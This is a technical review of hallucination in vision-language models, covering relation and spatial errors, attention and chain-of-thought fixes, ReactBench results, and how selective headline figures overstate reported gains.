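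Reefknot, another benchmark, tests models directly on the relation between two named objects. *ChainMPQ* (Wu, Wang and Cai, 2025) cites it for the claim that relation errors make up nearly 40% of all hallucinations. On Tri-HE, the share ranges from 31% to 56%, depending on the model and the judge, so no single figure is reliable.

Recent models still make many spatial errors. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 3,862 questions about 182 indoor scenes. Some questions are about the scene as it is, and others are about how it would look after someone moved an object or turned the whole layout. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing. It scored 67.1% on questions about unchanged scenes, so imagining a change isn't the only difficulty.

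The small Qwen3-VL-4B answered direction questions much less accurately when the direction was relative to an object in the scene (16.2%) than when it was relative to the camera (39.3%). Guessing would score about 26% on the object-relative questions, so the model may often have answered them from the wrong viewpoint.

*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 80.00% of the counting questions but only 42.86% of the questions on spatial relationships, where people scored 88.57%. The relationship scores are consistent with a set of only 35 questions, which would make them imprecise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

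### Where the model's attention goes

Several fixes for relation errors change the model's attention. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured LLaVA-1.5's attention as it produced an answer. Visual tokens made up 87.8% of the input but received only 4.2% to 16.4% of the attention after the first two layers. Qin and colleagues conclude that too little attention to the image is the main cause of errors about actions.

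That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because the researchers didn't compare right answers with wrong ones. They also asked four models about objects and actions in the same 1,500 pictures. The models were right about objects more than 90% of the time and did about 15 percentage points worse on actions. A general shortage of attention to the image would affect both kinds of question, so it could explain the gap only if actions need more attention, or attention to a more specific place.

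The method that Qin and colleagues propose does target specific places. To decide whether a player is catching or kicking a ball, for example, a model should look at the player's hands and feet. The method begins by finding the attention heads, the separate attention components within each layer, that respond to a change of verb. The researchers ask the same question with two verbs, such as "catch" and "kick", and compare a head's attention over the image in the two cases:

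sensitivity = |A − B| / (½ × (|A| + |B|))

A and B are the lists of attention weights for the two verbs, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the hands and 0.2 to the feet for "catch", and the reverse for "kick". Its sensitivity is 0.849 / 0.825, or about 1.03. A head whose attention stays the same scores 0. The most sensitive heads were in the middle layers. Disabling them lowered accuracy much faster than disabling random heads did, so the model relies on them.

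When the model answers a new question, the method takes the five most sensitive heads in a layer and finds the visual tokens to which they give the most attention. It then removes any that the five least sensitive heads also favour, since these are usually background. For the tokens that remain, it raises the raw attention scores of every head in the layer:

new score = old score + β × |old score|

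With β at its usual value of 1, a score of 2 becomes 4 and a score of −2 becomes 0. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, so either change makes the token's weight about 7.4 times as large relative to that of a token whose score stays the same.

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy before and after this change on two sets of yes/no questions about relations. Some of R-Bench's questions mark the two objects in the picture with coloured boxes or masks.

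| Test | Action relations | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| MMRel, photographs | 71.12% → 78.08% | 50.25% → 54.61% |
| MMRel, generated pictures | 69.06% → 71.60% | 50.41% → 54.05% |
| R-Bench, whole picture | 78.05% → 79.10% | 78.21% → 79.08% |
| R-Bench, marked objects | 62.94% → 74.46% | 60.85% → 75.19% |

The 7-point gain on actions in MMRel's photographs looks real, because the model got better at rejecting false claims without becoming much worse at accepting true ones. The published accuracy and F1 imply that correct "no" answers rose from about 22% to 31% of all questions, while correct "yes" answers fell only from 49% to 47%.

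The larger gain on R-Bench's marked objects is doubtful. By the same calculation, correct "yes" answers about actions rose from 51% to 72% of all questions, but correct "no" answers fell from 12% to 2%. The results for another model, ShareGPT4V, imply that "yes" is the right answer to at least 74% of these questions. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore do about as well as LLaVA-1.5 with the fix.

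Qin and colleagues report that a method built for actions also helps with spatial relations, with relative gains of 0.80% to 23.57% across four models. All the gains above 10% come from R-Bench's marked objects. On MMRel, the models gained 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points and ended between 54% and 57%, when random guessing would score 50%. So the method helps somewhat with positions, but most of the problem remains.

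The method's biggest relative gain on actions, 22.94%, comes from AMBER's questions about whether two objects touch, where accuracy rose from 58.41% to 71.81%. But Han and colleagues measured 73.9% for the same model on AMBER's relation questions without any fix. The unaltered model in Qin and colleagues' test said "no" far too often, and the fix mostly brought its accuracy back to the level that others report as normal.

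Written answers improved only slightly. GPT-5-mini graded one-sentence descriptions of the relation from 0 to 10, and the average scores rose by 0.06 to 0.19 points. The method adds almost no response time, whereas visual contrastive decoding (VCD) roughly doubles it.

AdaptVis, which was designed for spatial relations, also changes attention, by an amount that depends on the model's confidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with six kinds of question from 3DSRBench, a set of questions about three-dimensional scenes. Average accuracy rose from 44.47% to 46.07%, but guessing would score 45.83%. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 57.8% on questions about whether one object faces another, but fell by an average of 1.4 points on the other five kinds. Across a wider set of 18 tasks, AdaptVis gained 0.69 points.

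### Splitting the question into a chain

ChainMPQ leads the model through a relation one part at a time. For the question "Does the dog chase a disc in the image?", it first asks five others:

- Where is the dog?
- Where is the disc?
- What is the dog chasing?
- What is the disc being chased by?
- What is the relationship between the dog and the disc?

Before asking these questions, the method strengthens the image features that match the words "dog" and "disc". The model answers the two questions about location separately, and its answers become context for the remaining questions. From the third question on, the method also records the visual tokens that received the most attention, up to 20, and raises their attention scores in later steps. Finally, the model answers the original question.

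Wu, Wang and Cai tested this on four models and compared it with calibration, the fix proposed with Reefknot. Calibration detects low-confidence answers and adjusts their token scores using an intermediate layer. The table gives accuracy on MMRel.

| Model | Unaltered | Calibration | ChainMPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.02% | 63.50% | 65.20% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.58% | 62.05% | 65.14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.10% | 71.36% | 73.52% |
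| InternVL3.5 | 71.44% | 74.45% | 75.21% |

Calibration requires no extra questions, yet it achieved well over half of ChainMPQ's gain on every model except InstructBLIP, where it achieved 59%. This is another case in which adjusting token scores reduced errors other than those about object existence. On R-Bench, ChainMPQ gained between 2.7 and 6.6 points.

Carrying attention from one step to the next seems to help. Without it, LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.12% on MMRel, about 3 points lower than with it. When the only question asked before the original one was about the relationship, the score was 61.52%. The full chain takes 3.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 for the unaltered model. A short version, with only the two location questions and the relationship question, scored 63.78% in 1.5 seconds.

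The chain has a logical weakness: some of its questions assume the relation that the model is supposed to check. "What is the dog chasing?" has no right answer if the dog is asleep, and models tend to accept false premises. Labels for actions can also be uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a man riding a surfboard, and the benchmark's answer to "Does a man stand on a surfboard?" is "no". People usually stand on a surfboard to ride it, so the unaltered model's "yes" may have been right.

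Wu, Wang and Cai say that scores were lower for spatial relations, but they give no separate figures. They suggest this may be because the square patches a model cuts a picture into don't line up with the edges of objects. That could make the model less precise about an object's position, but it wouldn't explain why a model confuses the viewer's left with someone else's.

### Measuring positions in three dimensions

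Geo3R uses other programs to estimate the geometry of a scene instead of relying on the vision-language model. After the model or a separate detector marks the relevant objects, these programs outline each one, estimate its distance and orientation, and work out the camera's focal length and tilt.

From these estimates, Geo3R calculates where each object is. If the camera is level, an object's height above the camera is:

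height = (pixels above the centre of the picture × distance) / focal length in pixels

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels. A lamp 2 metres away and a street sign 10 metres away appear 100 and 50 pixels above the image centre, respectively. The lamp is 100 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.2 metres above the camera, and the sign is 50 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.5 metres above the camera. The sign is higher, although it looks lower in the picture. If the camera is tilted, Geo3R rotates the coordinates so that "up" is opposite to gravity.

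For questions such as what is on a bench's own left side, it also measures positions from the bench's centre and rotates them to match the direction the bench faces. The model then receives the picture, with the objects marked, and a written summary of the measurements.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested Geo3R on 18 tasks with 17,493 questions, where guessing would score 41.67%. With Geo3R, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 55.07% to 65.97%, about the same as GPT-5 on its own (65.93%). Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 65.34% to 72.40%. On comparing heights, the kind of problem in the example above, both models improved from about 54% to about 72%.

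Nearly all of Geo3R's benefit came from its written summaries of measured positions. On 3DSRBench, Qwen3-VL scored 57.1% alone, 68.1% with Geo3R, and 58.1% with Geo3R when the researchers left out the summaries. When they kept the summaries but removed the picture from the final step, it scored 69.1%, so the model could answer these questions about as well from the text alone.

The measurements don't help every model or every task. LLaVA-1.5 rose only from 43.23% to 46.10%, perhaps because it reasons poorly even with good information. Jing and colleagues found something similar when they gave a small LLaVA a correct written list of relations. Gemini 3 Flash lost 5.7 points on judging directions from the camera's viewpoint. APC-VLM, another method that uses outside tools, lowered Qwen3-VL's average accuracy by 7.92 points. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute that drop to APC-VLM's narrow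 design and to failures of the small detection models it relies on.

### Do fixes for objects help with relations?

Qin and colleagues also took three methods designed to reduce invented objects and tested them on action relations. The methods were VCD, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) and VAF, which adjusts attention to strengthen the visual signal. Each comparison below pairs one of five models with one of five tests.

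| Method | Comparisons with higher accuracy | Change for LLaVA-1.5 on MMRel photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 14 of 25 | −6.45 |
| ICD | 8 of 25 | +2.18 |
| VAF | 10 of 25 | −3.10 |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 25 of 25 | +6.96 |

VCD's results fit the push towards "yes" that Bendre and colleagues found in questions about objects. It raised accuracy for all five models on R-Bench's questions about marked objects, where the right answer is usually "yes". On MMRel's questions about actions in photographs, it reduced LLaVA-1.5's correct "no" answers from about 22% to 15% of all questions, so the model accepted more false claims.

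Other tests, such as those of DoLa on AMBER, also give little reason to expect that methods that reduce object errors will reduce relation errors. On Tri-HE, Wu and colleagues found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's overall error rate from 21.73% to 28.89%, though that comparison doesn't separate object errors from relation errors. OPERA, which is meant mainly for object errors, changed LLaVA-1.5's average on the 18 spatial tasks by only 0.2 points.

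That last result is only limited evidence against the method, because LLaVA-1.5 was already close to guessing on those tasks. A method that helps a model use the information it already has would have had little to use. The same applies to AdaptVis and calibration in that test. Results on Qwen3-VL, which starts well above chance, would be better evidence of whether such methods can help with spatial relations.

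Transfer from relations to objects looks more promising, but the gains are small. Qin and colleagues' method, which was built for actions, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 87.07% to 88.63% on the random set and from 85.83% to 87.17% on the popular set. VCD, which was built for objects, scored slightly lower, at 88.37% and 86.20%. One possible reason is that a model has to find both objects to judge a relation, but can find an object without judging what it is doing.

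### Training data, encoders and attention

A lack of training examples may explain only part of why models get relations wrong. Captions on the web rarely mention that the cup is to the left of the plate, and Kamath and colleagues found little reliable data on spatial relations in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images. But neither giving more weight to captions with prepositions nor further training on the researchers' own examples solved the problem. Liu, Emerson and Collier found that a model's accuracy on a relation had little to do with the number of training examples of that relation.

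Later evidence supports this explanation better. Li, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions that a program generated from measured 3D scenes, using different rooms from those in the test. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 65.7% overall, and from 39.9% to 76.7% on unaltered scenes. The right data can evidently make a large difference, but the model's average on six other spatial benchmarks rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, so much of what it learned was specific to these kinds of question. Six models that other developers trained for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1% on SpaceCast-Bench, barely better than guessing.

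Familiarity with particular objects seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues found that relation error rates for the object pairs each model mentioned most often were only 1.2 to 3.6 points lower than for all pairs. But how often a model mentions a pair is a poor measure of how often it saw that pair in training.

A different explanation is that the image encoder loses the layout. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tests this by asking three models to copy 15-by-15 grids, each shown once as a picture of text characters and once as a picture of black and white squares. F1 was 34 to 54 points lower for the squares. The models can therefore preserve a detailed layout when it consists of characters. The encoder may keep less detail about plain squares, or the language model may have learned to read positions only from text.

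The training experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B suggests that the encoder isn't the main obstacle. Li, Su and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained only the later parts, so the features must already have contained much of the layout that the model needed. They also gave models a written description of the original 3D scene, which raised accuracy by an average of 30.7 points for the proprietary models they tested and 10.9 for the open-weight ones. The stronger models can apparently reason about positions described in words, but they often fail to work them out from the image.

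The explanation that models attend to the wrong region fits the evidence on actions better than the evidence on positions. VAF, which strengthens the visual signal, lowered accuracy on MMRel's action questions for all five models, so more attention to the image isn't enough. Qin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.08% on the photographs when they excluded background tokens and 74.88% when they didn't. InstructBLIP gained even more from this step, but its connector compresses the whole picture into 32 tokens and the method selects up to half of them, so that gain can't depend on isolating a small region such as a hand.

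A model can tell whether a hand is holding a cup by looking at the hand. To decide whether the cup is behind the plate, it has to find both objects, estimate their distances and compare them. Stronger attention to the cup and plate doesn't provide that comparison. This may be why the same change in attention gained 7 points on actions in photographs but left spatial accuracy near 55%, while written measurements raised Qwen3-VL's spatial accuracy by 11 points.

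## Reasoning: when thinking step by step helps and when it hurts

A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion drawn from content that the model saw correctly. For example, a model might correctly count three cups and five saucers but conclude that there are more cups. If it had miscounted the cups as six, the same conclusion would be sound reasoning, and the mistake would be in perception. The final answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's written chain-of-thought to tell the two errors apart.

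### Telling the two kinds of error apart

In MM-THEBench, Huang and colleagues compared the reasoning of 14 models with steps that people had checked in advance. The benchmark has 1,340 questions, each with about four necessary steps. A language model, working from text alone, matched each model's reasoning to these steps and marked hallucinations by type.

On the image questions, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had the highest accuracy, 70.62%, but its reasoning covered only 58.34% of the necessary steps. Only 23.38% of the steps it wrote matched a necessary step. The others could still be true, because a true but unnecessary step also counts as a mismatch. On a separate scale where 100 means no hallucination, all 14 models scored between 90 and 96.

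Fewer than 15% of correct answers followed reasoning that contained a hallucination, compared with more than 30% of wrong answers. Perception errors were the most common type, but on their own they were only weakly linked to wrong answers. Reasoning errors were linked much more strongly, with or without perception errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning errors do more damage. This may be partly because conclusions usually come last, so the model has little chance to recover from a reasoning error.

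Another approach is to compare a model's answers with and without written steps. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) used this approach with pictures of overlapping shapes, asking which shape was in front. Seven open models produced 3,014 cases where the direct answer was right but the answer after reasoning was wrong. In 57% of these, the reasoning ended with a false statement about which shape was in front. In 24%, the model stated the true order but still chose the wrong option, which is a reasoning error in the strict sense. In the rest, the model stated no order.

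The models had answered correctly from the same pictures, so the false statements aren't ordinary perception errors. Probes on three of the models could also recover the true order from the hidden states while the model was writing a false one.

### ReactBench's four tasks

ReactBench, by Zhou and colleagues, tests how chain-of-thought affects several error types. It has 50,012 questions about 4,678 images, divided into four tasks, each built around a suspected cause of hallucination.

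| Task | Suspected cause | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects | Co-occurrence bias | A photograph with one of two commonly paired objects removed, such as the mustard on a hot dog | 19,140 |
| Altered attributes | Language prior | A photograph in which an object has an unusual attribute, such as a flat, ribbon-like rope | 7,668 |
| Comparing images | Poor comparison between images | A photograph before and after one object is added, removed, moved or replaced | 10,956 |
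| Dense counting | Limited perception of detail | An unedited photograph of many objects of one kind | 12,248 |

The researchers searched the labels of Visual Genome's photographs for strong associations. They kept pairs of objects that appeared together at least 50 times and in at least 20% of the images containing one of the two. Attributes had to meet similar thresholds. An image-editing model then altered the photographs, and annotators accepted only about 40% of the results.

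The questions are yes/no, multiple-choice or short-answer. Those about erased objects and altered attributes also come in four wordings. For the flat rope, the first is a direct question about its shape, and the second adds that rope is normally thin and round. The third is a question about where the thin, round rope is, which falsely assumes that the rope has its usual shape. The fourth is a choice between "thin and round" and an absurd alternative, "rusty", and the right answer is "neither".

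Eleven models answered every question twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they reasoned.

| Model | Erased objects | Altered attributes | Comparing images | Dense counting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −1.6 | +3.2 | −6.2 | −7.5 | 63.4% → 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.2 | +8.9 | −3.5 | −1.1 | 54.1% → 56.3% |
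| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | −5.6 | +8.0 | −10.0 | −8.6 | 65.1% → 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +0.2 | +7.1 | −4.6 | −20.1 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B* | −8.4 | +7.3 | −11.6 | −8.4 | 58.6% → 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.3 | +6.0 | −12.1 | −10.8 | 52.2% → 48.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 | +6.5 | −3.4 | −6.4 | 58.6% → 56.8% |
| InternVL2.5-26B* | −3.5 | +5.1 | −13.6 | −7.0 | 51.9% → 47.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −5.6 | −3.8 | −7.1 | −3.5 | 45.4% → 40.4% |
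| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | +14.5 | +2.1 | +6.7 | −4.9 | 32.5% → 37.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.3 | −2.9 | +4.1 | −0.2 | 42.3% → 42.8% |

Reasoning helped nine models with altered attributes but hurt nine on comparing images and all eleven on counting. InternVL2.5-8B got worse on every task. The two LLaVA models improved at comparing images, although they started from only about 30%.

The rows with an asterisk deserve less weight. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error rates on individual questions are almost exactly the 7-billion-parameter version's rates multiplied by a constant, such as 0.92 for all twelve attribute questions under the ordinary prompt. InternVL2.5-26B's rates on erased objects are also almost exactly a constant multiple of InternVL3-8B's. Separate tests would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the averages below leave out both models.

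### Which questions account for the changes

If reasoning weakened a model's language habits, it should help the model answer simple questions about an altered attribute. The published results for each question make it possible to check this.

| Wording of the attribute question | Average change in accuracy, nine models |
|---|---|
| Direct | −2.2 |
| With a reminder of what is normal | −0.8 |
| Assuming something false | +6.3 |
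| With an absurd alternative | +12.2 |

All of the average gain came from questions with misleading wording, so reasoning seems mainly to help models reject misleading questions. Accuracy on the direct short-answer question also rose for eight of the nine models, by 2.8 points on average across all nine, which is some sign of a weaker language habit. But on the direct yes/no question, where the right answer is "no", most models said "yes" more often.

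Answers also shifted towards "yes" in counting. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct became more likely to accept the true number when a question suggested it (from 49% to 70%), but also more likely to accept a wrong one (from 29% to 53%). All nine models also did worse when asked for the exact number with no suggestion, by 4.9 points on average, so the loss on counting isn't only a change in how readily models agree.

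Qwen3-VL-4B's 20-point drop is harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell by 6.8 points on exact counts but by 40 on multiple-choice counts. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, so a model that listed dozens of objects one by one may have run out of space before answering.

The results for comparing images partly reflect a tendency to answer "no". Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually answered "no" when asked whether anything had changed, which was wrong, and nearly always answered "no" when asked whether nothing had changed, which was right. With reasoning, its error rate fell from 74.0% to 56.5% on the first type of question but rose from 6.3% to 55.7% on the second. When models had to describe the difference in their own words, reasoning lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on average.

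Training a model to reason may also affect it differently from prompting it to reason. On comparing images, the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 78.7%, while the Instruct version scored 73.5% without reasoning and 63.5% when prompted to reason. On counting, however, the Thinking version scored 64.0%, below the Instruct version's 66.9% without reasoning.

### What the written steps reveal about causes

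Zhou and colleagues also had a language model read the reasoning behind wrong answers and label the errors. For altered attributes, it labeled 49.8% of errors as stating what is normal without inspecting the object, and 33.3% as inspecting the object but describing it as normal. In another 13.2%, the model identified the unusual attribute but then rejected it. For example, one model described a sink as metallic and probably stainless steel, then answered "white ceramic".

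Faulty shortcuts accounted for 49.1% of counting errors. For example, one model multiplied three rows by three coins and answered nine, but one row had four coins. Another 30.9% of errors came from losing track while listing objects one by one, and 20.0% from missing scattered objects.

These labels are useful descriptions, but they can't confirm the causes that the tasks were built around. For erased objects, the labelling model's instructions stated that learned associations had caused the error, so the model only chose which kind. Written steps also may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A model that writes "the rope is thin and round" might have failed to detect the rope's shape, or detected it and written the usual description anyway.

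### Does reasoning draw attention away from the image?

Many researchers attribute the harm from step-by-step reasoning to a loss of attention to the image. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text grows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five perception tests, and the one examined in detail paid less attention to the image.

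Some of this decline happens only because the text gets longer. If attention is spread equally over 600 image tokens and 100 question tokens, the image gets 86% of it. After the model writes 700 more tokens, the image's share falls to 43%, even though attention is still spread equally. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using the image.

When Liu and colleagues altered hidden states to change the length of reasoning, accuracy generally rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. It peaked at shorter lengths on perception tests than on mathematics tests. In MM-THEBench, the correlation between reasoning length and hallucination was at most 0.13 for perception errors and 0.23 for reasoning errors. Harder questions may cause both longer reasoning and more hallucination.

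Showing the model the image again is a more direct test. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) did this at regular intervals during reasoning and improved results by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. In Zhang's tests, reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 9.2 points in six of the eight models, and showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. Neutral text of the same length, kept separate from the answer, changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 points, so length alone doesn't explain the losses.

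Zhang's explanation is that the answer follows whatever the model has written. To test this, Zhang mirrored 151 photographs used for left-right questions, which reversed the correct answers. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image, answers given without reasoning averaged 69.6. When the model kept its reasoning about the original photograph, minus the concluding sentence, the score fell to 3.4.

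Following one's own reasoning is sensible when the reasoning is right, but this result means that a false sentence in the reasoning is hard to undo. That may explain why showing the image again during reasoning helped slightly more than showing it afterwards. The result also fits a finding in *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) that hallucination-free reasoning almost always leads to a hallucination-free answer.

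The strongest current models seem less affected. None of the six frontier models that Zhang tested became less accurate when they reasoned. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the new image when the original was swapped for one that contradicted what they had written. Three others, tested with their built-in reasoning switched off, relied on their text instead.

### Fixes that return to the image

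Asking a model to check its work often fails to correct its errors. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to reflect after uncertain turning points such as "however", and it corrected itself in only 8 of 72 cases. In one example they traced, the model wrote "Let me check", but its attention to the image did not recover.

The V-STAR training method rewards attention to the image at points where the model is uncertain and adds practice in rechecking. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE's adversarial set from 82.3% to 86.9%, and its score on MMHal-Bench, graded from 0 to 6, from 3.50 to 4.12. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the MMHal-Bench score to 3.81, so half of the gain on that test required no special treatment of the image. On MMVP, a test of fine visual differences, the model's score stayed at about 47% after V-STAR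 training.

Tying each reasoning step to a place in the image may help more with counting and position. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trains models to write coordinates alongside their reasoning. Points worked particularly well for counting, and rewarding accurate boxes clearly improved performance on spatial tasks. Coordinates give the model a way to refer to each object, as printed numbers did in Chen, Xu and colleagues' tests with geometric shapes. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (2025) instead lets a model reason partly in visual tokens, so it doesn't have to describe depth or shape in words.

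### Why the same change can help and hurt

Zhang's tests suggest how step-by-step reasoning could both help and hurt. When answering directly, many models relied on the shortcut of treating the lower of two shapes as closer. Writing out the reasoning reduced this reliance in all 13 models tested, and InternVL3-8B became 4.8 points more accurate on pictures where the shortcut didn't help. But writing out the reasoning can also lead a model to use good evidence less. Qwen3-VL-32B read the overlap between shapes with 96.3% accuracy when it answered directly, but relied on that overlap less in its written reasoning.

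On this account, reasoning helps when the model's written claims are more accurate than its direct answers. If habit makes the direct answers right only 50% of the time and the written claims are right 60% of the time, reasoning raises accuracy by about 10 points. If the direct answers are right 90% of the time and the written claims 80%, reasoning lowers it by about 10 points. Zhang used this comparison to predict the effect of reasoning on depth questions about natural photographs, with an average error of 1.3 points.

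The same idea could explain much of ReactBench's pattern. A squirrel's quills are easy to describe, and once the model has written "quills", the answer "soft fur" no longer fits. Counting 30 cranes by listing them takes many claims, and one mistake makes the total wrong. Comparing two photographs from written descriptions fails if the descriptions leave out the small detail that changed.

Erased objects are a problem for this account. They are also supposed to expose a learned habit, but reasoning raised accuracy on them by only 0.7 points on average, and without LLaVA-v1.6 it lowered average accuracy by 1.0 points. Perhaps writing out the steps helps only when the model can describe something visible, which it can't do for a missing wheel.

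Reasoning can even make a model more likely to invent an answer. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, replaced the images in 13 spatial benchmarks with plain grey ones and added the option "cannot determine". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43.4% when it reasoned first.

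This explanation would be wrong for counting if models' written counts were as accurate as their direct ones and reasoning still lowered the score. Loss of attention to the image would be the better explanation if showing the image again before each written claim removed most of the drop. For attributes, the key test is whether reasoning also helps with direct questions. If it continues to help mainly when the wording is misleading, the gain is better described as resistance to trick questions than as a correction of language habits.

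## How the headline figure shapes claims of progress

A paper on a hallucination fix may contain hundreds of scores, but its abstract and introduction usually give only one or two. The researchers choose the model, error type, baseline and test settings behind those figures. Each choice can change the size of the reported gain, and sometimes which method looks best.

### The best result among several models

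In the introduction to their paper on visual contrastive decoding (VCD), Leng and colleagues report a "+18% improvement on MME". The figure covers only four of MME's 14 subtasks (existence, count, position and colour), and it comes from one of three models.

| Model | Total without VCD | Total with VCD | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 380.33 | 447.67 | 67.34 | 17.7% |
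| LLaVA-1.5 | 565.33 | 604.66 | 39.33 | 7.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 587.33 | 596.67 | 9.34 | 1.6% |

The maximum total is 800. Qwen-VL's gain is smaller than its standard error of about 15 points, so VCD may have had no effect on that model.

InstructBLIP's percentage gain is high partly because its starting score was low. The same 67 points would have been an 11% gain for Qwen-VL. Random guessing would score about 300 on these four subtasks. If only points above that count, InstructBLIP's gain becomes 84%, LLaVA-1.5's 15% and Qwen-VL's 3%. Percentage gains in MME score are therefore fairly arbitrary, and the change in points is easier to interpret.

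The same sentence in the introduction mentions a gain of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE. That result comes from Qwen-VL, on the popular set of questions about GQA's images. InstructBLIP's gains on POPE were all below 4 points. No model in the paper achieved both of the figures in that sentence, though a reader could easily assume that one did. The average gain in F1 across all 27 combinations of model and question set was 3.9 points, measured against sampling, which is a weak baseline.

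The more recent *Beyond Visual Enhancement* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the same practice. It describes AIMS, a method that steers the model's attention towards a changing mix of the image, the prompt and the text written so far. It reports that AIMS reduced CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one invented object, by up to 27.1%. That figure is the best of nine results, from three models with three decoding settings each. The average reduction was 16% and the smallest was 6%.

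An "up to" figure also tends to grow with the number of settings tested. If a method has no effect and its measured gains vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of nine results will show a gain of about 3 points on average, and the best of 27 about 4.

### A different winner for each error type

The method that ranks first can differ by error type. The table gives F1 rankings for the unaltered LLaVA-1.5 and the five methods that Peng and colleagues compared on AMBER's yes/no questions.

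| | Existence | State | Number | Relation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HA-DPO | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DoLa | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| EFUF | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Unaltered | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| VCD | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

SENTINEL scored highest on existence and relations, DoLa on state (such as colour and shape) and HA-DPO on number. A paper on DoLa could truthfully report the best score on state, although DoLa came last on relations. VCD came last overall but second on state. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it came first on state, 2.4 points ahead of SENTINEL.

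Some of these rankings mean little because the scores are so close. On the smaller model, for example, the top three scores for state are within 0.8 points of each other. DoLa's last place on relations is much clearer, because it scored more than 10 points below every other entry.

Methods rank in the same order on AMBER's overall F1 as they do on existence questions. Existence questions heavily influence the overall F1, so anyone who chooses a method by that figure is largely choosing by performance on existence questions.

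The choice of test matters just as much. Peng and colleagues say in their abstract that SENTINEL can reduce hallucinations by over 90%. This holds on the caption test Object HalBench, where the share of responses with an invented object fell by 92%. On AMBER, the share of image descriptions with an invented object fell by 59%, and the number of wrong answers to yes/no questions fell by 16%. On HallusionBench, which tests reasoning about images and includes visual illusions, the number of wrong answers fell by about 1%.

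Two of the alternatives to SENTINEL improved results on one test but worsened them on another. RLAIF-V and TPO, both forms of preference training, reduced the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object by 85% and 89%. But accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 46.9% to 35.4% with RLAIF-V and to 40.1% with TPO. HA-DPO ranks far behind both on Object HalBench, where it reduced the share by only 30%, but ahead of both on HallusionBench, with 47.7% accuracy.

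### HALC's results in two papers

A method's scores may also depend on who tests it and how. *HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a decoding method that rechecks certain words, including nouns, adjectives and prepositions, as the model writes them. A detector finds the part of the picture that best matches the word. The model predicts the word again from several crops around that area, and the method contrasts the predictions. An image-text matching model then chooses among the candidate texts.

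Chen and colleagues report that HALC's average gains on MME are 10.7% for existence, 18.3% for position, 19.4% for colour and 20.2% for count. Their published scores show that these percentages compare HALC with the average of five alternatives: greedy decoding, DoLa, OPERA, VCD and LURE, which uses a separate model to revise answers. On count, OPERA, VCD and LURE all scored below greedy decoding, which lowered the average and made counting appear to have improved most. Compared with greedy decoding alone, HALC's gains are 6.9% for existence, 15.8% for position, 19.7% for colour and 9.8% for count.

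Chen and colleagues also scored MME in a non-standard way, and tested only one model, MiniGPT-4. Instead of asking MME's yes/no questions, they had the model describe each picture and searched the description for the relevant word. The model could therefore lose points by not mentioning something it had recognised.

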